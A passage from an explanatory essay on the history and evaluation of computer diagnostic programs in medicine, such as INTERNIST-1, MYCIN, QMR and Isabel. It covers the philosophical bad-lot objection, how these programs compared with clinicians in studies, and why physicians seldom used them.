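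Richens and colleagues presented their method as closer to the way doctors reason. *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023) disputes this. It describes clinicians as comparing the patient with an imagined typical person and working back through the patient's history, without imagining cures. The test on written cases cannot settle the disagreement, because it measured only the answers, not how doctors reached them.

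*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "counterfactual" in a different sense. Its system measures how a language model's confidence in a diagnosis changes when a finding is removed or altered. This improved average accuracy for all seven models tested. In the example of H and R, removing the finding would lower H from 63% to 49% and R from 52% to 0.5%, so this method would also favour R. But it measures how strongly the finding supports a disease, so a disease that merely shares a cause with the finding could also show a large drop.

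### The best of a bad lot

All these methods compare only the diseases in the model. In the test by Richens and colleagues, the correct disease was always one of them. INTERNIST-1's developers likewise chose only test cases whose major diagnoses had profiles in the program. Van Fraassen's objection applies to the cases these tests leave out, where the patient's disease is not in the model.

The rule "believe the best available explanation" moves from comparing explanations to claiming that one of them is true. That step is justified only if there is reason to think the truth is probably among the explanations considered, and van Fraassen thought people had no general reason to believe this. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, point out in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that the objection stands even if the best of all possible explanations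 is always true, because people can choose only from those they have thought of.

A physician may later think of another disease, but a program's list stays the same until someone changes its knowledge base. The program can also give a disease a high probability when a much better explanation is missing from the list. Suppose diseases X, Y and Z are equally common, each patient has only one of them, and a patient's findings occur in 2% of patients with X, 0.1% of those with Y and 60% of those with Z. A program that lists only X and Y gives X a probability of 95%, which reflects only how much better X explains the findings than Y does. If someone adds Z, the probability of X falls to 3%.

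One reply is to add an "other" hypothesis, that none of the listed explanations is true, so that the list covers every possibility. The philosopher Peter Lipton made a proposal of this kind. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, objects with the example of someone who comes home to find the lock broken and valuables missing. A break-in would explain this, but the hypothesis that nobody broke in explains nothing. Any explanation, however poor, would therefore be a better explanation than its denial.

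"Other" can have a probability even if it explains nothing, but someone has to estimate how often unlisted diseases produce the patient's findings. If "other" is as common as X and produces these findings in 0.01% of cases, X has a probability of about 95%. If "other" produces them in 2% of cases, X's probability falls to 49%, and at 60% it falls to 3%. X's probability therefore depends almost entirely on an estimate that is hard to make without knowing what the missing diseases are. A hospital could make a rough one from past patients whose final diagnosis was not on the list.

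QMR-DT's leak probabilities, which Richens and colleagues also used, are a limited version of "other". They help a program account for a stray finding, but work much less well when a disease is missing from its list, because they treat unexplained findings as independent of one another. Suppose a patient has five findings, each with a leak probability of 1%. In the model, the chance that all five arise from unlisted causes is 1 in 10 billion. But if an unlisted disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and causes each of the five findings 80% of the time, the true chance is about 1 in 30,000.

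Jonah Schupbach replied to van Fraassen that a bad list is not the fault of the inference, which can only work with the hypotheses it receives. Dellsén rejects this defence. A ranking method may be sound when the list is faulty, and developers can use the distinction to decide what to repair, but it does not help a patient whose doctor acts on the result.

Another reply is to require the best explanation to be good enough in absolute terms. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, argues that an explanation can be justified without comparing it with rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough". A minimum posterior does not work, since X passed with 95%. A program could instead check how well the disease predicts the findings, but the right disease may predict them poorly. If 20 independent findings each occur in half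 of the patients with a disease, only about 1 in a million of those patients will have all 20. The program would have to compare the patient with others who have the disease, and allow for findings that come from a second illness. Fixed thresholds had already kept the Present Illness Program from accepting some correct diagnoses in Sherman's test.

The third reply is to draw a weaker conclusion. The philosopher Theo Kuipers would infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the full inference only late in an inquiry, once a person has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. A program with a fixed list cannot meet this condition alone, because it has no information about what the list omits. It can rank the diseases on its list and leave the conclusion to a physician,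 who may know of other candidates. Drawing a weaker conclusion seems the safest of the three replies, though some patients need treatment before anyone can finish searching for other explanations.

### A less probable disease may come first

A program can also use its ranking to decide what to test next. The philosopher Stathis Psillos suggested that abduction could select plausible hypotheses for testing and Bayes' rule could then evaluate the results. Choosing the wrong hypothesis to test wastes a test and some time, but does not by itself produce a wrong diagnosis.

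A less probable disease is often more worth testing for than the most probable one. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 90% chance of a strained muscle and a 4% chance of a blood clot in the lung. If missing the strain would do 1 unit of harm and missing the clot would do 100, the expected harm is 0.9 units for the strain and 4 for the clot. The physician should therefore test for the clot first if the test is reasonably safe.

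Neither the posterior nor expected disablement includes the harm of missing a disease. Richens and colleagues observe that the candidates below first place matter for triage and for choosing tests, and that rare diseases include many serious ones. Their method improved most on lower-ranked candidates and rare diseases, so it could make a dangerous disease easier to notice, but it would not move a disease up the list for being dangerous. MYCIN's certainty factors sometimes mixed harm with probability. A program could instead store the harm of missing each disease as a separate number, so that a physician can see that the clot is improbable and test for it anyway.

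## How did the early programs compare with clinicians?

In narrow fields the early programs matched experienced clinicians and sometimes beat them. In general medicine they did less well, and the evidence is weaker. Researchers tested most of the programs on written cases because hardly any were in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reported in 1987 that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians.

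### Abdominal pain in Leeds

During 1971, De Dombal's group tested its program on 304 emergency patients who came to one surgical unit in Leeds with abdominal pain that had started within the past week. A registrar, a surgeon partway through specialist training, examined each patient. The researchers entered the registrar's findings into the computer but did not show the surgeons its answer. If the patient needed an operation, the operation usually settled the diagnosis.

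| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeon (newly qualified; 266 of the patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The senior doctors often had an advantage because they saw the patient some hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The program still diagnosed 279 patients correctly, compared with 242 for the senior doctors.

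Much of the gap came from distinguishing appendicitis from pain that needed no surgery. The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who turned out to have no surgical disease, while the program did so in six. The doctors also missed more real cases, recognising 75 of the 85 patients with appendicitis while the program recognised 84. Caution alone therefore doesn't explain their false diagnoses, because surgeons who would rather remove a few healthy appendixes than leave an inflamed one to burst should miss fewer real cases.

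The narrow field helped the program a great deal. The program chose among only seven diagnoses, and just eight of the 304 patients had a condition not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. Van Fraassen's worry that the right explanation may be missing from the list therefore had little effect on its results. The program could not be right about the eight patients, and the researchers counted them as failures, along with two patients whose findings the doctors could not agree on. The senior doctors named the correct condition in only one of the eight.

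One of the seven labels, however, was "non-specific abdominal pain", which mostly meant that nobody found a cause. It was the final diagnosis for 149 patients, so a program that gave everyone this label would have been right 49% of the time. The Leeds program was good at separating patients who needed an operation from those who did not, but for about half of all the patients, neither the program nor anyone else explained the pain.

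The group later reported similar results for 552 patients. The program was accurate in 91.5% of cases and the senior doctors in 81.2%, and the doctors' accuracy had improved during the trial.

The program did much worse in a later, larger trial. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports on eight centres, two of them in Leeds, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. The trial mainly tested whether the system helped doctors, but it also recorded how often the program itself was right. The disease the program ranked most probable matched the final diagnosis in 68.2% of 5,739 cases. That figure leaves out patients whose diagnosis seemed so obvious that the doctor did not use the computer, and including them raises it to just over 70%.

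Adams and colleagues point out that registrars had taken part in the original study, whereas the doctors in the new trial were more junior. This probably explains much of the drop. The program multiplied probabilities for whatever findings it received and could not detect when an inexperienced doctor had pressed on the wrong part of the abdomen. The reference data had also changed and now came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

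Before the computers arrived, the first doctor to see a patient was right 45.6% of the time, and the surgical team was right 57.9% of the time after its investigations. The program's 68.2% is higher than both, but the comparison is rough because the patients were different and the first doctors' figure counts the 14% of cases in which they offered no diagnosis as errors. The final diagnosis was also the one the hospital recorded at discharge, often after its doctors had seen the computer's answer. If a patient with vague pain went home without an operation, there was no independent confirmation of that diagnosis.

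### Judging MYCIN's prescriptions

Surgeons can check a diagnosis by looking inside the abdomen, but there is no similar way to check a choice of antibiotic. *Digital Futures Past* (2019), a historical essay on big data in medicine, explains that when experts disagreed among themselves, developers had difficulty knowing when the computer was right. MYCIN's developers had already faced this problem in a test on blood infections, where the specialists could not agree on the best treatment and the lack of blinding may have biased them.

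*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions with those of eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and the eight people prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the eight could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received and concealed the source of every prescription.

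Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment failed to cover a treatable organism |
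|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. They were a demanding comparison group, since three of them had published enough on meningitis to qualify as judges. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, on ten patients, so it is fair to conclude that it prescribed about as well as the specialists did. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their study's main limitation, but they had to keep it small because each judge was rating 100 prescriptions.

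MYCIN's score of 65% also partly reflects disagreement among the judges, so it does not mean that the program was wrong a third of the time. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges would have done. The other four would have added another antibiotic until the laboratory identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so no prescription could have satisfied all eight. The specialist with the lowest rating had chosen drugs that covered the organism in every case, while the specialist with the highest rating had failed to cover it in one.

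This well-known test measured diagnosis only indirectly, because the judges rated treatments. A prescription that covers enough organisms can work even if the prescriber doesn't know which one is responsible. The patients' own doctors covered every treatable organism, but they used two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

The best evidence that MYCIN inferred causes well is a case of tuberculous meningitis. Five prescribers prescribed either nothing or antibiotics that do not work against tuberculosis, while MYCIN recommended treatment that covered it. Yu and colleagues explain that one subtle clue was the week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission, and that a rare disease stays in a program once somebody has entered it. Myers had hoped for the same advantage when he started work on INTERNIST-1.

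### INTERNIST-1 against the hospital and the experts

INTERNIST-1's developers had a firmer standard for judging its diagnoses. Miller (2002) notes in an editorial that every diagnosis in the Massachusetts General Hospital's published conferences was confirmed by a definitive procedure, such as a biopsy, an autopsy or a laboratory test. The developers chose conference cases from 1969 because none from that year had been used with the program before, so they could not have adjusted its disease profiles to fit them. They also did not change the knowledge base during the test.

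The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. The developers compared the program with the hospital clinicians who had looked after the patients and with the expert who discussed each case at the conference. A correct diagnosis counted only if the program or physician had made it definitely or had ranked it first on a list left unresolved.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
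|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, at the top of an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total correct, out of 43** | **25 (58%)** | **28 (65%)** | **35 (81%)** |
| Definite diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Tentative diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 6 | 5 | 2 |

With so few cases, the gap of three diagnoses between the program and the hospital clinicians could easily be chance. The gap of ten between the program and the discussants probably is not. The program's firm diagnoses were about as accurate as the physicians'. It made 22, of which 77% were correct, compared with 74% for the clinicians and 73% for the discussants. The discussants found more diseases mainly because they were willing to name more.

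The clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed. Both found the other seven. The program overlooked these often for the same reasons that led it to attribute findings to the wrong cause.

The developers' choice of cases limits what the result can show. Before entering any case, they read the final diagnoses of 42 cases and dropped the 23 that had a major diagnosis with no profile in the program. This is reasonable in a test of the program's reasoning, but a physician with a real patient cannot do it, because nobody knows in advance whether the program covers the disease. If the program found 58% of the diagnoses it had profiles for, and had profiles for 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, it would find only about 41–44% of all of them, compared with the hospital clinicians' 65%, which needs no such correction.

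The people running the program also had the advantage of knowing the diagnoses when they translated each published case into INTERNIST-1's vocabulary. Knowing the diagnosis could influence their judgement when they chose the closest match for an awkward finding, though nothing suggests that they cheated.

Even a perfectly neutral translator would have passed on work that physicians had already done. The findings for the woman with chronic active hepatitis included a liver scan and several antibody tests, which doctors presumably ordered because they already suspected something of the kind. Any program given such a record benefits from those suspicions and doesn't have to decide, as the hospital clinicians did, which of several hundred possible tests a sick patient should have. INTERNIST-1 could request more information, but it could get only what the published case contained.

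Miller and colleagues thought the program had done remarkably well for something so simple, but they said it was not reliable enough for clinical use. They also said that conference cases were unsuitable for proving it reliable enough.

### Four commercial programs

By the early 1990s physicians could buy diagnostic programs for internal medicine, including QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Iliad and Meditel ranked diseases with Bayes' rule, DXplain used what *Data Processing and Text Mining Technologies on Electronic Medical Records* calls a pseudo-probability, and QMR used weighted scores derived from INTERNIST-1's.

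Researchers compared all four programs in 1994. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult real cases and listed the diagnoses they thought reasonable for each. Each program then produced a ranked list from the same cases. The correct disease was on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. No program came first on every measure.

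*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a systematic review (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016), breaks down the last of these results by program for 63 of the cases. Meditel suggested 39% of the diagnoses on the experts' lists, DXplain 38%, QMR 30% and Iliad 27%. These figures don't favour Bayes' rule over points, since the two Bayesian programs had the highest and lowest scores. The four programs also differed in their knowledge bases and vocabularies, so the test could not isolate the effect of the ranking method.

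The experts supplied the cases and the standard for judging the programs' answers. Nobody measured how often physicians who did not know the answer would have found the correct disease, so the results don't show how the programs compared with clinicians.

*Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) found that, in the same 105 cases, whether a program found the correct disease was related to whether its knowledge base included that disease, but not to how many diseases the program listed. Programs that listed more diseases therefore don't seem to have had an advantage in the figures of 52% to 71%, even though a longer list has more chances to include the right disease.

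This result is only partly reassuring. Programs tend to produce long lists when the findings are vague. A longer list is more likely to include the right disease, but vague findings make that disease harder to identify, so the two effects could cancel out. The result also doesn't show how often a physician who read only the first few lines would see the correct diagnosis.

### QMR on referred patients

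A study in Calgary tested the diagnostic program QMR on patients from a hospital teaching unit. The researchers started with 1,144 consecutive patients admitted between 1991 and 1993, and kept the 154 who had come for investigation of an undiagnosed illness and whose diagnosis the hospital eventually confirmed. Two of the researchers extracted the information available when each patient was referred and removed the admitting doctors' impressions. Two other physicians, who knew QMR but were not experts in it and did not know the outcomes, separately entered the findings into the program.

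The correct disease was among QMR's first five suggestions in 62 cases (40%) for one physician and 56 (36%) for the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. It was first in 23% of cases and somewhere on the list in 65%. The 65% is in the same range as the results from the 1994 test, so a program that lists the right disease about that often may put it where a busy physician would see it only about four times in ten.

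Seventeen of the patients had a disease that was missing from QMR's knowledge base. Leaving them out raises the two results to 45% and 41%, so missing diseases explain only a small part of the failures. Three cases give a better idea of the rest:

- A 75-year-old man had a swelling on the chest wall, a cough and a fever. QMR put the correct diagnosis first, a rare bacterial infection called thoracic actinomycosis.
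- A 42-year-old woman had fever, nausea, headache and pain in the lower abdomen. QMR listed more than 200 diseases, with the correct one, an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube, at number 156.
- A 54-year-old man with several complications of diabetes developed arthritis, fever and growing drowsiness. QMR listed 85 diseases, none of them correct. He had a staphylococcal infection of the blood and a joint, and the researchers thought a clinician would have recognised the signs of a general infection at once.

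The rare disease was easy to diagnose because its findings were distinctive, and a large memory is most useful in such cases. The diabetic patient's case shows the long-standing difficulty of deciding which findings belong together when a person already has other illnesses.

The Calgary researchers concluded that QMR had limited effectiveness in their setting. Other doctors had not been able to diagnose these patients, and the researchers did not record how often physicians would have been right given the same referral information. The 36–40% figure is therefore not evidence that the program was worse than a doctor.

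### One program, four scores

Researchers had by then tested QMR on several kinds of case, and the results for its first five suggestions hardly look like those of a single program:

| Test cases | Number of cases | Correct disease in QMR's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Published conference cases, with all the final information entered | 27 | 93% |
| Teaching cases with one disease each (the comparison with QMR-DT) | 23 | 91% |
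| Difficult cases summarised by experts (1994) | 105 | 35% |
| Patients referred to the Calgary hospital | 154 | 36–40% |

The versions of QMR were not identical, but no update explains a difference of more than 50 points. The biggest change was in the case information. The Calgary team entered only what was known at referral, whereas the conference cases included the results of a full investigation. The Calgary researchers point out that clinicians want help at the earlier stage, because they seldom need a program once all the results are in. A score on fully investigated cases mostly measures whether a program can recognise a disease after physicians have uncovered it.

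Riches and colleagues pooled 28 studies of general diagnostic programs, old and new, and found that the programs listed the correct disease 70% of the time. Individual results ranged from 25% to 98%, which makes the average hard to interpret. Among the older programs, Meditel averaged 81%, DXplain 68%, QMR 64% and Iliad 62%, but these figures can't be used to rank the programs because they came from different cases.

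Pooling results can also obscure what a figure measures. The review reports that QMR's lists covered 89% of the reference diagnoses in Calgary. That appears to be the share of patients whose disease was in the knowledge base, since the lists contained the right disease in 65% of cases.

Only seven of the 33 studies with figures on accuracy compared a program with people, and in one of the seven the people were students. Together, the seven show a small advantage for the programs that could be due to chance. If the clinicians found the correct disease in 50% of cases, the usual conversion puts the programs at about 55%, but anything from 37% to 72% would be consistent with the data. Results also varied between the studies more than chance would explain. This doesn't prove that programs and clinicians are equally good, because the range is wide enough to include a large difference in either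 direction.

Riches and colleagues rated the choice of cases as a particularly serious source of bias across the studies. Researchers had often excluded patients for doubtful reasons or had not selected them at random. Only three of the 36 papers described a program used while the patient's case was still open, and manufacturers had paid for some of the research. The review left out programs for a single specialty, so it omits the Leeds trial. That trial is still the best direct comparison from this period, because it included nearly every eligible patient, gave the program the findings one of the doctors had collected, and could usually check serious diagnoses against the results of an operation.

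Later direct comparisons have been small. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* tested two newer programs, Isabel and Memem7, on cases that included 50 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of the study's authors, doctors without specialist expertise in the cases, tried the same 50 and identified 14 (28%). Both programs identified more, though only Isabel's lead was statistically significant. The comparison favors a program that prints a long list over a physician who writes down a few possibilities, and two of the study's authors are not a representative sample of physicians.

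Long lists make a program less useful, which a count of its correct diagnoses doesn't show. In the studies that Riches and colleagues reviewed, QMR listed an average of 48.5 diseases per case in one, and Meditel averaged 40.6 and 46.5 in two others. A physician cannot investigate 48 diseases, and would have to pick out the likely ones using the same judgement that the program was supposed to supply. However, a program that is right no more often than the doctor can still make valuable suggestions. In the 1994 test, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the ten experts had not considered but agreed were relevant when they saw them.

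## Did clinicians diagnose better when they used these programs?

In most trials, clinicians diagnosed only slightly better when they used these programs. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) describes a trial of Iliad and QMR at three American universities that had not helped to develop either program. The 216 participants were faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students in equal numbers. Each worked through nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients, first listing possible diagnoses unaided and then revising the list after using one of the programs.

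The correct diagnosis was on the list in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. One participant's data went missing, which left 1,935 attempts:

| | On the list afterwards | Not on the list afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Correct diagnosis not on the list before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| **Total** | **879** | **1,056** | **1,935** |

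Users who had missed the right diagnosis added it 20% of the time, and users who already had it dropped it 15% of the time. The losses cancelled half of the gains. Users could list no more than six diagnoses, so they may sometimes have dropped the right one to make room for a plausible suggestion from the program.

Students gained most. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, give figures for faculty and residents alone, whose accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. The students' accuracy must therefore have risen from about 26% to 35%, still well below that of doctors working without a program.

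QMR improved the quality of users' lists of diagnoses more than twice as much as Iliad did, although Iliad covered 920 diseases and QMR only 623. Users dropped the correct diagnosis about equally often with either program, so QMR's advantage probably came from helping them add the correct diagnosis more often.

The trial had no group that reconsidered the cases without a program, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about a hard case twice.

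### Other trials of the same kind

In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006), Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues tested Isabel, a program for children's illnesses that accepts ordinary English and returns ten suggestions, on 76 British paediatricians and students. They gave each participant up to 12 cases and hid each case once the participant had answered, to reduce the effect of a second look. After consulting Isabel, participants left out a diagnosis that an expert panel considered essential in an average of 5.0 cases, down from 5.5. The consultation typically took one extra minute. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that sells Isabel.

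The largest improvement came in a narrow specialty. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors* (2016), Segal, Athreya and colleagues gave 26 clinicians eight cases, mostly of children's joint and immune diseases. With books and the web available, the clinicians missed the correct diagnosis 28% of the time. After they used SimulConsult, a Bayesian program that takes account of when each finding began, they missed it 15% of the time. Emergency physicians' error rate fell from 36% to 14%, close to the 11% of specialists working unaided, while general paediatricians' fell only from 41% to 32%. The lead author worked for the program's maker, and the scoring accepted a general category such as "arthritis" as correct.

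Riches and colleagues pooled five before-and-after studies, including the trial of Iliad and QMR. By the usual conversion, the average effect would raise a clinician's success rate from 50% to about 57%. The five studies found similar effects, whereas the programs' own accuracy had varied widely from study to study. Clinicians seem to gain only a little accuracy even from a program that often lists the right disease.

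### What gets lost between the program and its user

A program can help with a diagnosis the user has missed only if the user enters findings that lead it to the right disease and then recognises that disease on the list. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program lists the right disease in half of the cases the user missed, and the user picks it out in 40% of those. The user would then correct 20% of the missed diagnoses, which is about what happened with Iliad and QMR. A fairly accurate program can therefore produce a small gain.

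Accuracy is first lost when the user chooses which findings to enter. Ramnarayan and colleagues published five participants' summaries of one short case, and all five differed. In the SimulConsult study, seven attempts went from right to wrong after clinicians consulted the program. Records of what the clinicians typed showed that they had omitted findings, misread them, entered them without the age of onset, or added findings that were not in the case. Some users had also rejected a diagnosis that the program ranked highly.

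Clinicians' first ideas about a diagnosis can influence how they use the program. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (2003), Berner, Maisiak and colleagues asked 70 residents to diagnose four difficult cases with QMR. When used as well as possible, QMR listed the correct disease among its first 20 suggestions in every case. Residents who had already thought of the right disease were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently.

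When QMR's diagnosis matches its user's, the match is weaker evidence than a second physician's agreement would be, because the user chooses which findings to enter. A resident who suspects lupus looks for its findings and enters them, and the program returns lupus. A resident who suspects an infection in the same patient may leave those findings out as unimportant. The program could have helped the second resident far more, but he gave it worse information.

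The second loss occurs when the user reads the list. In an example from Ramnarayan and colleagues, a child might have had either a simple viral cold or an infection of the brain or its lining. The participant listed neither, and he changed nothing after Isabel suggested the brain infection. Riches and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians ignored a correct diagnosis the program had shown them.

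The evidence is mixed on whether long lists of suggested diagnoses made the programs less useful. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) had 108 physicians use QMR on written cases that varied in difficulty and in how well QMR could handle them. The physicians did better when QMR's information was better, and they chose the correct diagnosis more often when QMR displayed it. They could use a helpful suggestion even when it appeared among irrelevant ones. The study did not test the same physicians without QMR, so it can't show how much the program helped overall.

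In the later study, the residents held strongly to their initial diagnoses, an effect psychologists call anchoring. When they did change their minds, the change depended on whether the correct disease was among QMR's first ten suggestions.

### Giving the advice first

The early programs made this difficulty almost inevitable because physicians consulted them after collecting the findings. Psychologists had found in the 1970s that by then physicians have already formed a few hypotheses and used them to decide what to ask. Kostopoulou and colleagues tested whether suggestions would work better if physicians received them before asking questions.

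In one study, 297 general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the English health service, diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a disease more common than the correct one could explain some of the symptoms. One patient, for example, had ovarian cancer that could be mistaken for irritable bowel syndrome. A control group worked unaided. An early group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. A late group gave a diagnosis first and then saw the diseases that their questions had not yet ruled out.

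The control group was right 63% of the time, the late group 65% and the early group 69%. The early list produced roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients compared with the control group, and the doctors who saw it did not ask noticeably more questions or take longer. The doctors' experience made no detectable difference.

Only the early group did significantly better than the control group, but this doesn't establish that early advice is better than late advice. The likely ranges for the two effects overlap widely, and the four-point gap between the groups could be chance. The early list may also have helped for a reason unrelated to anchoring. The researchers made it by entering the patient's age, sex, medical history, medicines and main complaint into DXplain, and two GPs on the team checked the result. The doctors therefore didn't have to choose or code any findings, and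 every list included the correct disease, which a program working alone in a surgery would sometimes leave out.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

In 1990 Miller and Masarie, two of the builders of INTERNIST-1, argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that few physicians had accepted diagnostic programs partly because early developers had chosen too ambitious a model of what a program should do. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician enters the patient's data, answers the program's questions and waits for its diagnosis. Shortliffe, whose own program MYCIN worked this way, agreed in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991) that the model wasted physicians' skill as observers and gave them too little control.

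Miller recalls that the INTERNIST-1 group realized few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run INTERNIST-1 directly, and getting an account required a government grant. When personal computers became powerful enough, Miller and Masarie rebuilt the program as QMR, a set of tools that a physician could use for a few seconds or minutes at a time.

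QMR worked at three levels. At the simplest, it was an electronic textbook that could sort INTERNIST-1's disease profiles to show, for example, which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus. At the middle level, it combined a few findings. Given a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it listed 135 possible diagnoses, with a bacterial infection of the heart lining first. At the top level, it could analyse a whole case, much as INTERNIST-1 had done.

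A physician could also propose a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings it explained, the expected findings the patient lacked, and the findings worth checking next. The list of missing findings can directly counter anchoring, but a physician who is confident in the wrong diagnosis has little reason to ask for it.

The redesign also fixed some of INTERNIST-1's attribution errors. According to van Ginneken's *Diagnostic Support* (1999), QMR distinguished causes and predisposing factors explicitly and handled related findings better. It also let the user keep a finding under consideration after a diagnosis had explained it, so the physician, who could examine the patient, decided what a disease had really explained. In the earlier example of portal hypertension and a bleeding ulcer, a physician could keep the vomited blood under consideration and look for a second cause.

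Sales of QMR eventually faltered, and the program is no longer available. Miller suspects that the company trained its customers too little. His group gave free copies to physicians at an annual meeting and found that a one-hour lecture and demonstration was not enough training. Highly capable clinicians became regular users only after trying the program on their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

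Training may well have affected sales, but it doesn't eliminate anchoring. The 70 residents had two to four hours of instruction and two months of access to QMR before their test, and they still stuck to their first diagnoses.

### Why so few physicians used the programs

The most obvious explanation for the low uptake is the time it took to enter a case. Riches and colleagues report an average of 22 minutes for Meditel, 30 for DXplain and up to 240 for QMR in one study. Much of this time went into translating the patient's history into a fixed vocabulary. Van Ginneken adds that most specialists still kept paper records in the 1990s, so physicians had to type in facts that were already on paper.

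*Medical diagnostic decision-support systems* (Miller, 1994) reported that no general diagnostic program was in wide use, although simple diagnostic systems were widespread. Some of these interpreted electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Such programs receive their data straight from the machine and address a question physicians already want answered. Miller also warned that proving a program works would not guarantee its acceptance, since culture and money matter as much as technology.

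Isabel offers a partial test of whether slow data entry kept clinicians from using diagnostic programs. It accepted free text, took between one and six minutes, and listed the correct diagnosis in 89% of cases in the studies that Riches and colleagues pooled. Yet when clinicians had open access to it, only 7.9% reported using it more than once a week. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, junior doctors at four children's clinics could consult it whenever they felt the need, but Kostopoulou and colleagues report that they sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time. Slow data entry was a burden, but removing it did not lead many clinicians to use the program.

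Perhaps physicians avoided these programs because they could not tell when to trust them. In van Ginneken's paradox, a physician who knows that a program covers the patient's disease area has already narrowed the problem and hardly needs the program. One who doesn't know this can't tell whether a disease is missing from the list because the program rejected it or because it was never entered, and so can't rule out what van Fraassen calls a bad lot, a set of candidates that doesn't include the true explanation. Textbooks are incomplete too, but a reader who looks up a disease discovers at once whether it is there.

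Mistrust can't be the whole explanation, because people who used the programs in studies generally reported being satisfied. The 2% figure suggests that most physicians never started using the programs, rather than trying them, finding them unreliable and giving up.

The remaining explanation is that physicians seldom looked for the kind of help these programs offered. The programs were designed for baffling cases, which Ramnarayan and colleagues argue are rare in practice. Errors also happen in ordinary cases, when a tired doctor settles too soon on a common disease. These doctors feel no need for help, and research has found that how difficult a case seems poorly predicts how well a clinician will diagnose it. This explanation best fits the evidence on Isabel, and it would apply even to a fast and accurate program.

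Doctors used the Leeds program for abdominal pain in three-quarters of the eligible cases in an eight-centre trial, even though they had to fill in a form and enter the findings by hand. They did so despite the program being much less accurate in ordinary hospitals than in its first trial. The program helped junior surgeons decide whether to operate, a decision they faced every night.

The results of that trial were much better than those for any general program. The first doctor's diagnosis was right 45.6% of the time before the computers arrived and 65.3% afterwards. The trial involved real patients, and the share of those with appendicitis whose appendix had burst also fell, from 23.7% to 11.5%. But the doctors had also begun to record findings on a structured form and to receive regular feedback on their accuracy. Because the trial compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups,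 it can't separate the effect of the program's probabilities from that of a more careful examination.

### Clinicians and patients with language models

Language models remove several of the obstacles that earlier programs had, since users can describe a case in ordinary words and ask for reasons. The models also do very well on written cases by themselves. But in trials, people using a model have done worse than the model alone, as with earlier programs.

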